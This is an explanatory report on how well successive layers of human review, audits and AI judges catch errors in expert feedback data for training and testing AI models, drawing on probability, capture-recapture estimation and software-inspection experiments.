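# Do Layers of Human Review Catch the Errors in Expert Feedback Data?

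## What expert feedback data is and how it is reviewed

Expert feedback data consists of the answers, grades, rankings, corrections and scoring guides that specialists write for training or testing AI models. Developers use specialists such as physicians, lawyers, engineers and mathematicians when a task is too hard for an ordinary worker to judge. Because specialists also make mistakes, developers often pay a second person to check the work, and sometimes a third to audit it. An audit is a later check, often of a sample, that measures or corrects the errors the earlier review missed. This arrangement is called layered review.

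Each layer of review takes experts' time, and is worth that time only if it catches errors that earlier layers missed. Evidence on how often that happens comes from probability theory, studies of software inspection and hospital medication checks, and audits of AI test sets.

### Kinds of feedback and what training does with them

After its initial training, a language model mostly continues text. Developers make it useful in a later stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises on problems whose results a program can check.

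A model cannot train directly on a person's choice of the better of two answers, so developers first convert these choices into scores. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a numerical score. The common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Further training then makes the model being trained more likely to produce high-scoring answers. If the specialist ranked the wrong answer first, that choice shifts the scores in the wrong direction, and training on those scores makes similar wrong answers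 more likely.

Other feedback is more detailed. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators marked 1,860 steps individually across 200 machine-written solutions to olympiad problems. They had to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step, even when its own arithmetic was correct. If an annotator misses an early error, the marks on later steps that depend on it can therefore be wrong too.

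When a specialist puts a wrong fact into a scoring guide, or rubric, the error spreads further still because it affects how every answer scored with that rubric is graded. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science test from OpenAI, gives each research problem a ten-point rubric of separately checkable items, which a language model uses to grade answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such rubrics to supply the reward during training.

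*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of how an expert's grade can affect a model's behaviour. Mathematicians scored machine-written proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those scores and received a reward of 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's. If an expert gave 1 to a fatally flawed proof, the verifier would receive no reward for correctly scoring it 0 and full reward for repeating the expert's mistake. The verifier's scores then became the reward for the model that writes proofs.

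### One proof, from marking scheme to final score

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a set of 435 graded proofs for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. One of the problems, from the 2025 US olympiad, asks for a proof that a polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Three language models each wrote a solution. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also drafted the marking scheme from the reference solution: one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, and two points each for a counting argument, a deduction about neighbouring zero coefficients, and the proof of a closing lemma. A proof with a flawed lemma could earn at most 5 of the 7 points. Experts judged about 85% of the marking schemes reasonable and of high quality, and graders had to treat the remaining 15% or so with caution.

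An expert then read the proof alongside the marking scheme, the reference solution and, optionally, a machine-generated judgement, and scored it from 0 to 7. For 41% of the proofs, a second expert scored the proof independently. The two scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases.

If the two graders' scores differed by more than one point, the graders began adjudication. They explained their reasons to each other and had to agree on a band: wrong (0), partial progress (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7). Ma and colleagues accepted that judgements would vary at first within the middle bands, and had the graders settle the difference through further discussion.

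A client that buys grading from a supplier can also audit the work after the supplier's own review. Pandit and colleagues hired the company Turing, which ran one round of marking and three rounds of review. The researchers then spot-checked the batches as they came in.

### A pipeline with several rounds

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on real office work, has one of the fuller published descriptions of layered review. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task pairs a request with a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet.

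A model first screened each submission for obvious faults, such as missing files, and the specialists were told to treat its comments as suggestions. A generalist then confirmed that the task met the project's rules. Next, someone from the same occupation judged whether the task reflected the actual work and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer went back and forth with the writer until the task met the standard. Every task had at least three human reviews, with an average of five. OpenAI's researchers also kept checking tasks after reviewers had approved them, which is an audit as this report uses the term.

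The reviewers came mostly from the same pool as the writers. The researchers read all the early tasks and promoted the people who consistently wrote good ones. This is a sensible way to find competent people, but it selects for skill at writing tasks, which may differ from skill at finding faults in someone else's work. Each later reviewer also saw a task that someone had already approved or repaired, and people sometimes put in less effort when they know that others share the responsibility, a tendency psychologists call social loafing.

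### Choices in the design

The second person sees the first person's judgement in open review but not in blind review. "Blind" also commonly means that reviewers are not told who made the work, so a pipeline can be blind in one sense and open in the other. When experts ranked finished GDPval work, the files carried no model names, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style could still reveal who made it, as when Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

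*RMA* (2026), a study of AI on research mathematics, used blind review. At least three mathematicians independently assessed the solutions to each problem, with system names hidden and the order shuffled. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used open review, showing its annotators machine-generated verdicts, error analyses and a guess at the first wrong step, with an instruction not to trust them by default. Starting from existing findings saves reviewers time but risks anchoring, where a judgement they have already seen influences their own. Blind review avoids anchoring, but it does not guarantee statistical independence, which would mean that one reviewer missing an error makes another no more likely to miss it. Reviewers who work separately can still use the same faulty marking scheme or miss the same subtle gap in a solution.

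Reviewers can also work in parallel or in sequence. The mathematicians in *RMA* worked in parallel, which lets a project measure how often they agree. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reviews tasks in sequence, so that engineers spend no time building a task that a first reader has turned down. The decisions, borrowed from academic conferences, range from "major revision" to "strong accept".

A layer of review may cover every item or only some. In *Xpertbench* (2026), at least one other expert examined each scoring guide, and senior specialists spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. A developer can use a random sample of that size to estimate how many errors remain in the other 70%, but checking the sample doesn't remove those errors.

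Studies differ in how they handle an item that a reviewer marks as wrong. Reviewers in *Xpertbench* sent the guide back to its writer until no issues remained. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reviewers proposed the changes themselves, making 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split scoring criteria. Wang and colleagues dropped a question if its writer and reviewer could not agree, which removes errors but also questions on which good scientists differ. In the medical test in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a rating went back to the clinician only when at least two of three model graders disagreed with it, so an error that the models shared with the clinician would not be sent back. The clinician's second decision was final.

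### When the check takes place

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which annotations can be checked. The first is after a machine has produced a draft and before any person works on it, the second is after the annotator has finished and before review, and the third is after review, when an auditor can examine the reviewer's decisions. For a graded proof, these would be a check of the machine-written marking scheme, a check of the expert's score, and an audit of the adjudicated score.

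Kothari and colleagues, who work at the data company Centific, argue for early checks because catching an error before annotation saves the annotator's and the reviewer's time, while catching it after review saves neither. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis borrowed from software engineering and manufacturing, and that nobody has tested it by running the same check at all three points. Their examples come from video labelling, where a machine draft is normal. Their error model also implies that the timing of checks changes how many errors remain at the end only if checks find a larger share of errors at one point than at another.

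Kothari and colleagues' literature survey is better supported. They examined 47 papers on annotation quality from 2022 to 2024 that had an explicit methods section, and looked for a statement of the stage at which checking took place. Two papers stated it, and both were surveys of existing practice that proposed no new method. None of the 31 papers from the main computer vision and machine learning conferences did, although all 47 reported how well their method worked. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that the count may miss passing mentions, but it means that most accuracy figures for error-finding methods are published without the stage they apply to.

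### Counting what review catches

Take a batch of 1,000 graded items, of which 100 contain an error, and one reviewer who reads them all. The figures are invented.

| | Reviewer marks as wrong | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, here 70%. The escape rate is the share that remains after all review, here 30%. The 20 correct items that the reviewer marks as wrong are false alarms, about 2% of the correct items but 22% of everything the reviewer flagged. They take up time, and a writer who accepts one may change a right answer to a wrong one. If a second layer finds 12 of the 30 remaining errors, its detection rate is 40%, and the escape rate for the whole pipeline falls to 18%.

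If the writers fix every error the first review finds and introduce no new ones, 3% of the batch is still wrong. A supplier can truthfully advertise that figure, but it depends heavily on how careful the writers were, since 90% of the batch was correct before anyone checked it.

In real projects, the total number of errors is hard to determine. The reviewers in *OfficeTown* made about one recommendation for every eight of the 32,274 criteria on record. This shows that they were active, but their detection rate also depends on how many criteria needed changing, which is unknown. To find a detection rate, a project has to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, or pay for a far more careful second review of the same items.

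### Mistakes and honest disagreement

All of these measures treat an item as either right or wrong. A plain mistake is one that its author would concede once someone pointed it out, such as a dropped minus sign or a theorem applied where its conditions fail. But two competent lawyers may both have good reasons for preferring different drafts of the same contract, and their disagreement can't be settled that way.

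How much of the disagreement between experts comes from error and how much from taste depends on the task. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges labeled 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. On GDPval the experts also weighed style, layout and relevance, and their agreement was 71% on a scale that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Some of that disagreement must be carelessness and some of it taste, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much is which. A project that counts every disagreement as an error will therefore overstate how much its reviewers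 catch, and forcing a consensus on matters of taste throws away the information that experts differ.

Agreement can also make judges look more accurate than they are. Dekoninck and colleagues infer from their 90.4% agreement rate that a single judge errs about 5% of the time, assuming judges err independently. But two judges who miss the same gap in a proof count as agreeing, so the true error rate is higher if such shared misses are common.

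### Why hard tasks are different

Reviewers can't check an open-ended proof or a business plan against a complete answer key, as they can with a multiple-choice quiz. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions but warned that these showed only one valid approach among possibly several. The annotator therefore has to work out whether a solution that departs from the reference is wrong or original.

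Grading one solution for *Hard2Verify* took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grade took another 63. The slowest took up to four hours. For GDPval, experts spent a little over an hour on each comparison, although the tasks take a professional about nine and a half hours on average. A grader can't redo all that work in an hour, so they have to decide which parts to trust. Dekoninck and colleagues designed their process knowing that judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem, and let them abstain when a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

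The reviewer may also know less than the writer. The generalist who does the first GDPval review can confirm that a nursing task follows the project's rules, but can't judge whether the nursing is correct. In a narrow field, the best-qualified person may already have written the answer, so someone less qualified has to review it.

As models improve, their errors also get harder to see. Shao and colleagues found that marking proofs by hand took longer as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler, so they had their verifier list possible faults for people to confirm, which is easier than finding faults from scratch. They dropped the human labels in the last two rounds of training, after quality checks showed that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgement. However, experts who only confirm listed faults are not shown the ones the verifier missed.

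## What probability says a second reviewer can add

The simplest estimate of what layered review achieves multiplies the initial error rate by the share of errors each check misses. Suppose a share e of a batch is wrong, the annotator has a detection rate of d1, and the reviewer has a detection rate of d2 for the errors that remain. In the model that Kothari and colleagues use to compare early and late checks, the share still wrong at the end is e × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2), and each further check multiplies this by one minus its own detection rate. If three people each catch 70% of the errors that reach them, a batch that starts out 10% wrong is 3% wrong after the first, 0.9% after the second and under 0.3% after the third. By this arithmetic, a developer can reach any standard by hiring enough reviewers.

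Kothari and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative. They don't mention that the multiplication depends on statistical independence, meaning that the second person must be as good at finding the errors the first one missed as at finding errors in general. The formula becomes true by definition if d2 is defined as the detection rate on whatever errors reach the second person. But then a project can no longer measure d2 by testing that reviewer on fresh work, because the errors left over from a first review may be of a different kind.

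### Some errors are harder to find than others

Some errors are usually harder to catch than others. Almost anyone reading a proof will spot a dropped minus sign, but few will notice a misapplied theorem. An error that the first reviewer overlooks was probably a hard one, so the second reviewer is more likely to overlook it too, even if the two have never spoken.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked this out for software faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They took the idea from research on backup software, where engineers had hoped that two versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. By 2001, when the survey *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) was published, experiments had shown that this assumption was untenable, because inputs that made one version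 fail tended to make the other fail too.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Give each error i a miss rate θ(i), the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer using a given method overlooks it. One reviewer then misses, on average, a share of the errors equal to the mean of θ. Two reviewers who use the same method and work blind both miss error i with probability θ(i)², so the share that both miss is the mean of θ². By the definition of variance,

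mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product formula's prediction. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. So applying the same method twice never does better than the product formula predicts, and in practice it does worse.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 20 are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. One reviewer misses 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones, or 26 in all. If all the errors were equally hard to catch, two reviewers would together miss 6.8, because the square of the mean miss rate, 0.26, is 0.068. But the miss rates have a variance of 0.102, which adds to the square to give 0.17, so the two reviewers miss 17 errors.

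| Reviewers | Missed if independent | Easy errors missed | Hard errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 |

The first reviewer finds 74 errors, the second adds nine and the third adds about two. They catch 74%, 35% and 14% of the errors that reach them, although all three are equally skilled and equally careful. A manager who saw only the third reviewer's results might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was careless or that the batch was nearly clean. Ten such reviewers would still miss seven of the hard errors between them.

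Littlewood and colleagues show that the same algebra holds when each error counts in proportion to the damage it does. In expert feedback data, a mistake in a scoring guide would then count more than a mistake in a single grade.

### A second reviewer who works differently

If the second reviewer uses a different method from the first, each error has two miss rates, θA(i) and θB(i), and the share of errors that both reviewers miss is the mean of their product. That equals the mean of θA times the mean of θB, plus their covariance. The covariance measures whether the errors that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer errors than it would if their misses were independent.

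Suppose that the second reviewer in the example recalculates results instead of reading the argument, and misses 30% of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones. Alone, this reviewer also misses 26 errors, so a test of individual skill would not distinguish the two reviewers. But together they miss only 4.2 errors, compared with 17 for two reviewers who both read the argument.

Littlewood and colleagues could test this with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults modelled on real ones from signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The share of each group that missed a fault served as an estimate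 of that fault's θ for the group. Some faults were hard for only one group. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

| Share of faults that both people miss | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
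| Both programs, if independent | 18.1% | 23.3% | 20.6% |

A single tester missed more faults than a single checker (48.3% versus 42.6%), but replacing the second of two checkers with a tester lowers the share of faults that both miss from 24.4% to 18.9%. On the first program, the mixed pair missed fewer faults even though the covariance was slightly positive.

These figures are calculated from individual results, since no pairs of students reviewed a program one after the other. Sampling noise also inflates the figures for matched pairs, though by less than a percentage point. The larger limitation is that the evidence covers 16 faults and newly trained students, so it shows that covariance can be negative but not how often it is.

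Much of the pattern came from one kind of fault, in the labels that tell the system which way trains may move over a stretch of track. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. The best pairing therefore depends on which kinds of error are common. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that if half the faults in a new program were label faults, two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair, missing 19.2% against 19.4%. But that calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, which they acknowledge makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. If it included the variation in their fault-by-fault figures, two testers would miss about 23%, and the mixed pair would do clearly better.

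We also know, without any data, that a mixed pair never misses more errors than the average of what two As and two Bs would miss. This follows from multiplying out (θA − θB)², whose mean can't be negative. A project that has no idea which method is better should therefore use one of each. If one method is known to be far better, using it twice can still miss fewer errors than a mixed pair.

### Misses that reviewers share

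The difficulty model assumes that reviewers catch or miss any given error independently. That assumption fails if two reviewers work from the same faulty marking scheme, or if one sees the other's verdict. Their misses can then be more correlated than the difficulty of the errors alone would explain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine models have since been superseded. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, and each model was wrong on roughly 30% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the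 time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes, which is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, but they weren't independent either.

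Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. With ten groups it explained 13.5%. Some of the remainder depends on how difficulty is defined. An item can be easy for people and hard for every language model, and Littlewood and colleagues would count that as difficulty because they define it by how often the method in use fails. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports the same problem with automatic graders that mark several answers to one question. The graders' errors differed sharply from what equally hard questions would have produced, but the study could not establish whether shared error or uneven difficulty was responsible.

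The escape rate is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the errors are hard to see, reviewers need more time or another method. A shared bias comes from the reviewers or their instructions, and more time with the same faulty marking scheme won't remove it.

A shared bias also makes repeated approval misleading. In an example from Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers although the shorter one is better, and later judges who also favor length approve the choice. To use invented numbers, suppose a label has a 90% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 95% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. After three approvals, someone who treats them as independent will put the chance at 99.7%. But if a bias makes reviewers approve this kind of wrong label 95% of the time as well, the three approvals carry no information,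 and the chance is still 90%. Yang and colleagues prove that under a lasting shared bias, a person who assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

They recommend that at some point a project stop asking whether a label is acceptable and have someone label the item from scratch. Under certain conditions, this can distinguish a correct label from one that is merely popular. Their procedure for deciding when to do this tracks bias and correctness jointly, which lowered the expected cost of review decisions by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two separately. That gain is modest for a method that requires knowing in advance how often each kind of reviewer errs.

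### When reviewers are wrong about correct work

So far every flag has been right. Kothari and colleagues count false alarms only as needless rework, which leaves out the correct answers that writers spoil by accepting them. Let f be the share of correct items that a reviewer wrongly flags, and suppose that the writer spoils every one of those items. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

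A reviewer with a detection rate (d) of 60% and a false alarm rate (f) of 5% reduces the error rate of a batch from 10% to 8.5%. The same reviewer raises a 5% error rate to 6.75%, fixing 3 errors in every 100 items and creating nearly 5. The break-even point is an error rate of f/(d + f), here 7.7%. If more reviewers with the same rates check the batch in turn, the error rate settles at 7.7% from either side, so repeated review makes careful writers' work worse and improves only the work of careless ones.

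This is the worst case because it assumes that writers can't defend their work. If they successfully contest four out of five false alarms, the effective f is 1%, and the error rate in the batch falls from 5% to about 3%. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends heavily on whether writers can contest changes or the reviewer overwrites their work.

Later layers are even less useful when some errors are harder to find than others. As the easy errors disappear, each new reviewer finds a smaller share of those that remain, but can still wrongly flag just as many correct items. Suppose the 100 errors in the earlier example are in a batch of 1,000 items, and the first two reviewers raise no false alarms. The third reviewer then has 17 errors left to find and 983 correct items to review, and finds two or three of the errors. If that reviewer wrongly flags more than about one in 420 correct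 items, and the writers accept the reviewer's judgment each time, the third layer adds more errors than it fixes. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it would fix two or three errors and create about 20.

### Planting errors to see how many come back

Planting known errors is one way to estimate how many real ones reviewers have missed. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) trace this method in software engineering to a 1972 proposal by Mills, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. If reviewers find 90% of the planted errors, they have presumably found about 90% of the real ones, so dividing the number of real errors found by 0.9 gives an estimate of the total.

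The method works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted errors are much easier to find. Suppose the project in the worked example plants only easy errors. A single reviewer finds 90% of those and 74 real ones. Dividing 74 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 82 real errors, so 8 appear to remain when 26 actually do.

Researchers still use seeding. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, used it to test an automatic checker. People could judge whether the 316 problems the checker flagged in 60 papers were real, but nobody knew how many it had missed. The researchers therefore inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers, ran the checker three times on each paper, and counted how many it found. The resulting detection rate applies to authors' own mistakes only if the inserted mistakes are similar to them.

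Real mistakes make better seeds than invented ones. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents into which experimenters had put back defects that the original authors had made or that were found later in development. The railway experimenters also took their faults from fieldwork. But someone had to find each of these errors before it could be used as a seed, so seeding leaves out the errors that nobody ever finds, which are probably the hardest.

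### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). A biologist catches and marks n1 animals, releases them, and later catches n2, of which m carry a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, the population is about n1·n2/m.

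For reviewers, n1 and n2 are the numbers of errors each one found, and m is the number both found. The share of the first reviewer's finds that the second also found, m/n1, estimates the second reviewer's success rate on all errors. If two reviewers find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The project has to record who found which error. Open review invalidates the calculation, because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's list will agree with much of it.

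Even when the second review is blind, the estimate is too low if some errors are harder to find than others. In the worked example, each reviewer finds 74 errors. Both find 65 of them, nearly all easy, and together they find 83. The estimate is 74 × 74 / 65, or about 84, which suggests that one error remains when there are 17. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small samples, also gives 84. When difficulty varies, the second reviewer finds fewer new errors and the two lists overlap more. The larger overlap lowers the estimate, which makes the review look more thorough than it was.

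Tests on documents with known defects support this finding. Briand and colleagues used inspections in which six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre read each document, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the individual results into teams of every size from two up and compared several estimators with the true number of defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met their accuracy standard, which was a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. The estimator they recommend, which allows for defects of unequal difficulty, was typically 27% too low with three inspectors. Some others were closer on average but occasionally very inaccurate, in one case giving 15 times the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation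 and proposed correcting it with experience from past inspections. Most annotation projects have fewer than four people review each item, so they would be using the method where it is least accurate.

False alarms push the estimate the other way, making it too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, using part of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To estimate how often one file of the proof relies on something in another, they used a simple text search as one "capture" and a complete index of such uses as the second. Only 82% of the search's matches were genuine, so the estimate was 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times the true count. When one capture is a complete list, this follows from the algebra, however many genuine uses the search misses.

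Reviewers' lists also contain false alarms, which raise the estimate and can cancel the other bias by accident. If each reviewer in the worked example also raises seven false alarms, all different, and nobody removes them, the estimate becomes 81 × 81 / 65, or 101. That is almost exactly the true number of errors, but neither reviewer's list is any more reliable. Counting one error as two because the reviewers describe it differently also raises the estimate, which is why two people reconciled the defect lists in the inspections that Briand and colleagues used.

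### Correcting for an auditor who makes mistakes

An audit of finished work gives a simpler number, the share of sampled items that the auditor marks as wrong. That share isn't the error rate, because auditors miss errors and raise false alarms as well. If the auditor has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share flagged will be d·e + f·(1 − e), and solving for e gives

e = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

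If an auditor catches 70% of errors, wrongly flags 2% of correct items, and flags 8% of a sample in total, the estimated error rate is 8.8%. Epidemiologists use this calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, so more than half of the apparent prevalence came from false positives. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the false positive rate came from just 32 uninfected people, one of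 whom tested positive. An audit of mostly correct work has the same weakness, because when errors are rare, a small uncertainty in the false alarm rate can be larger than the estimated error rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges. Its running example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher, so a dataset that is 95% correct would score only 87%. To correct the score, people must first label a set of examples to measure the judge's error rates. In one of the paper's worked cases, it takes about 200 labeled examples to bring the confidence interval under ten percentage points, however many items the judge marks.

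The correction fails if the auditor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover an error rate from that. The correction also fails when d equals f, because the auditor is then as likely to flag a correct item as a wrong one.

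A less visible problem is that d has to be the same for the audited items as for the items used to measure it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a language model's accuracy on 164 pairs of items, used the result to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. Layered review breaks the assumption because the earlier layers remove the easy errors. In the worked example, an auditor as good as the reviewers detects 74% of errors in fresh work but only 14% of the 17 errors that survive two reviews. An audit of the whole batch therefore finds about 2.3 errors, and dividing by 0.74 gives an estimate of about three. To get 17, the project would need to measure the auditor's detection rate on errors that two reviewers had missed, which requires someone who can find those errors.

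## Experiments on code inspection and review

Software engineering has one of the longest records of measured human review. In a 1976 article in the *IBM Systems Journal*, Fagan set out a procedure for inspecting programs, and companies were still using versions of it twenty years later. Fagan reasoned that errors cost more to fix the later they are found, so people should look for them as early as possible, and code should move to the next stage only after its author has corrected every known error.

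An inspection has three steps. In preparation, each reviewer reads the code alone. The reviewers then meet the author, and one of them paraphrases the code a few lines at a time while the others point out faults. Finally, the author repairs the faults. In Fagan's version, reviewers prepared only to understand the code and looked for faults in the meeting, but many companies came to expect reviewers to look for faults beforehand.

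Inspections are convenient to study because reviewers write down the page and line of each suspected fault, so a researcher can trace who found what. A fault they miss may show up later when someone tests or uses the program. *What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, reports that one bibliography on the subject had well over 200 entries by 1997. Many were case studies of a single company's experience. A case study can show that a team of four found plenty of faults, but not how many a team of two would have found in the same code.

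### The trial at Lucent

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested this on a live product. From June 1994 to December 1995, they followed a team at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company, while it wrote a compiler with about 55,000 lines of new code. The team inspected all of the new code, in 88 pieces of about 300 lines each.

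For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose how many reviewers would read it (one, two or four) and whether to use one team or two separate teams. If there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. They then randomly selected the reviewers from a pool of 11 developers, six from the project and five from elsewhere in the company, with occasional help from six others. The 11 regulars had at least five years at the company and training in inspection, though few knew the programming language well. They worked without checklists.

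One of the researchers joined the project and sat in on 125 of the 130 meetings. The researchers counted a report as a true defect only if the code's author had to change what the program did or how efficiently it did it. They made this judgment after the author had attempted the repair, because they reasoned that authors understand a problem better by then.

| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, no repair between | Two teams, repair between |
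|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 inspections | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | none | none |

Porter and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers at Lucent caught more defects per thousand lines of code than single reviewers did, but neither a team of four nor two separate pairs did better than one pair. Two people reading separately did as well as two on one team, and two separate pairs did as well as one team of four. Lucent's standard had been four reviewers. Since the hours spent rose with the number of reviewers, Porter and colleagues suggested that the company could use two without losing anything.

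The arrangement with repair between the two reviews is the closest match to layered review of expert feedback, where the second reviewer usually sees work that someone has already corrected. It found no more defects than the version without repair when the researchers compared inspections from the same period. With pairs of reviewers, it also raised the typical wait before the final meeting from about 10 working days to 20. The second of two single reviewers generally found fewer defects than the first, but the second of two pairs did not. The researchers had promised to drop anything that threatened the product's schedule, and code authors complained that they were doing twice the work, so only nine inspections used this arrangement, which is too few to settle much.

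### Different finds, but no more of them

The reviewers' lists hardly overlapped. In at least half of the inspections by pairs and by teams of four, no defect appeared on more than one person's list. Separate teams reading the same code also found almost entirely different defects. Individual reviewers found as many defects per line in a team of four as in a pair. Teams of four should therefore have found nearly twice as many defects as pairs, but their final lists were no longer than the pairs' lists.

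Porter and colleagues consider whether the meeting explains the missing defects. Teams of four rejected a larger share of their members' reports than pairs did, and they did not find more new defects during the discussion. Some of the rejected reports may have been correct. Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, object that about 80% of the reports going into these meetings were not true defects, so a team that rejects more of them may simply be filtering better. The pattern also can't have been very strong, since Porter and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that the rejection rate, 26% overall, was apparently unrelated to the arrangement.

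Large meetings also can't explain why two pairs did no better than one pair. Each pair held its own small meeting, and the two pairs found few of the same defects. If this result is real, each of the two pairs found only about half as many defects as a lone pair would have. Perhaps people read less carefully when they know that another team has the same code. It is at least as likely that the data were too noisy to show a real gain, because the pieces of code differed greatly in how many defects they started with.

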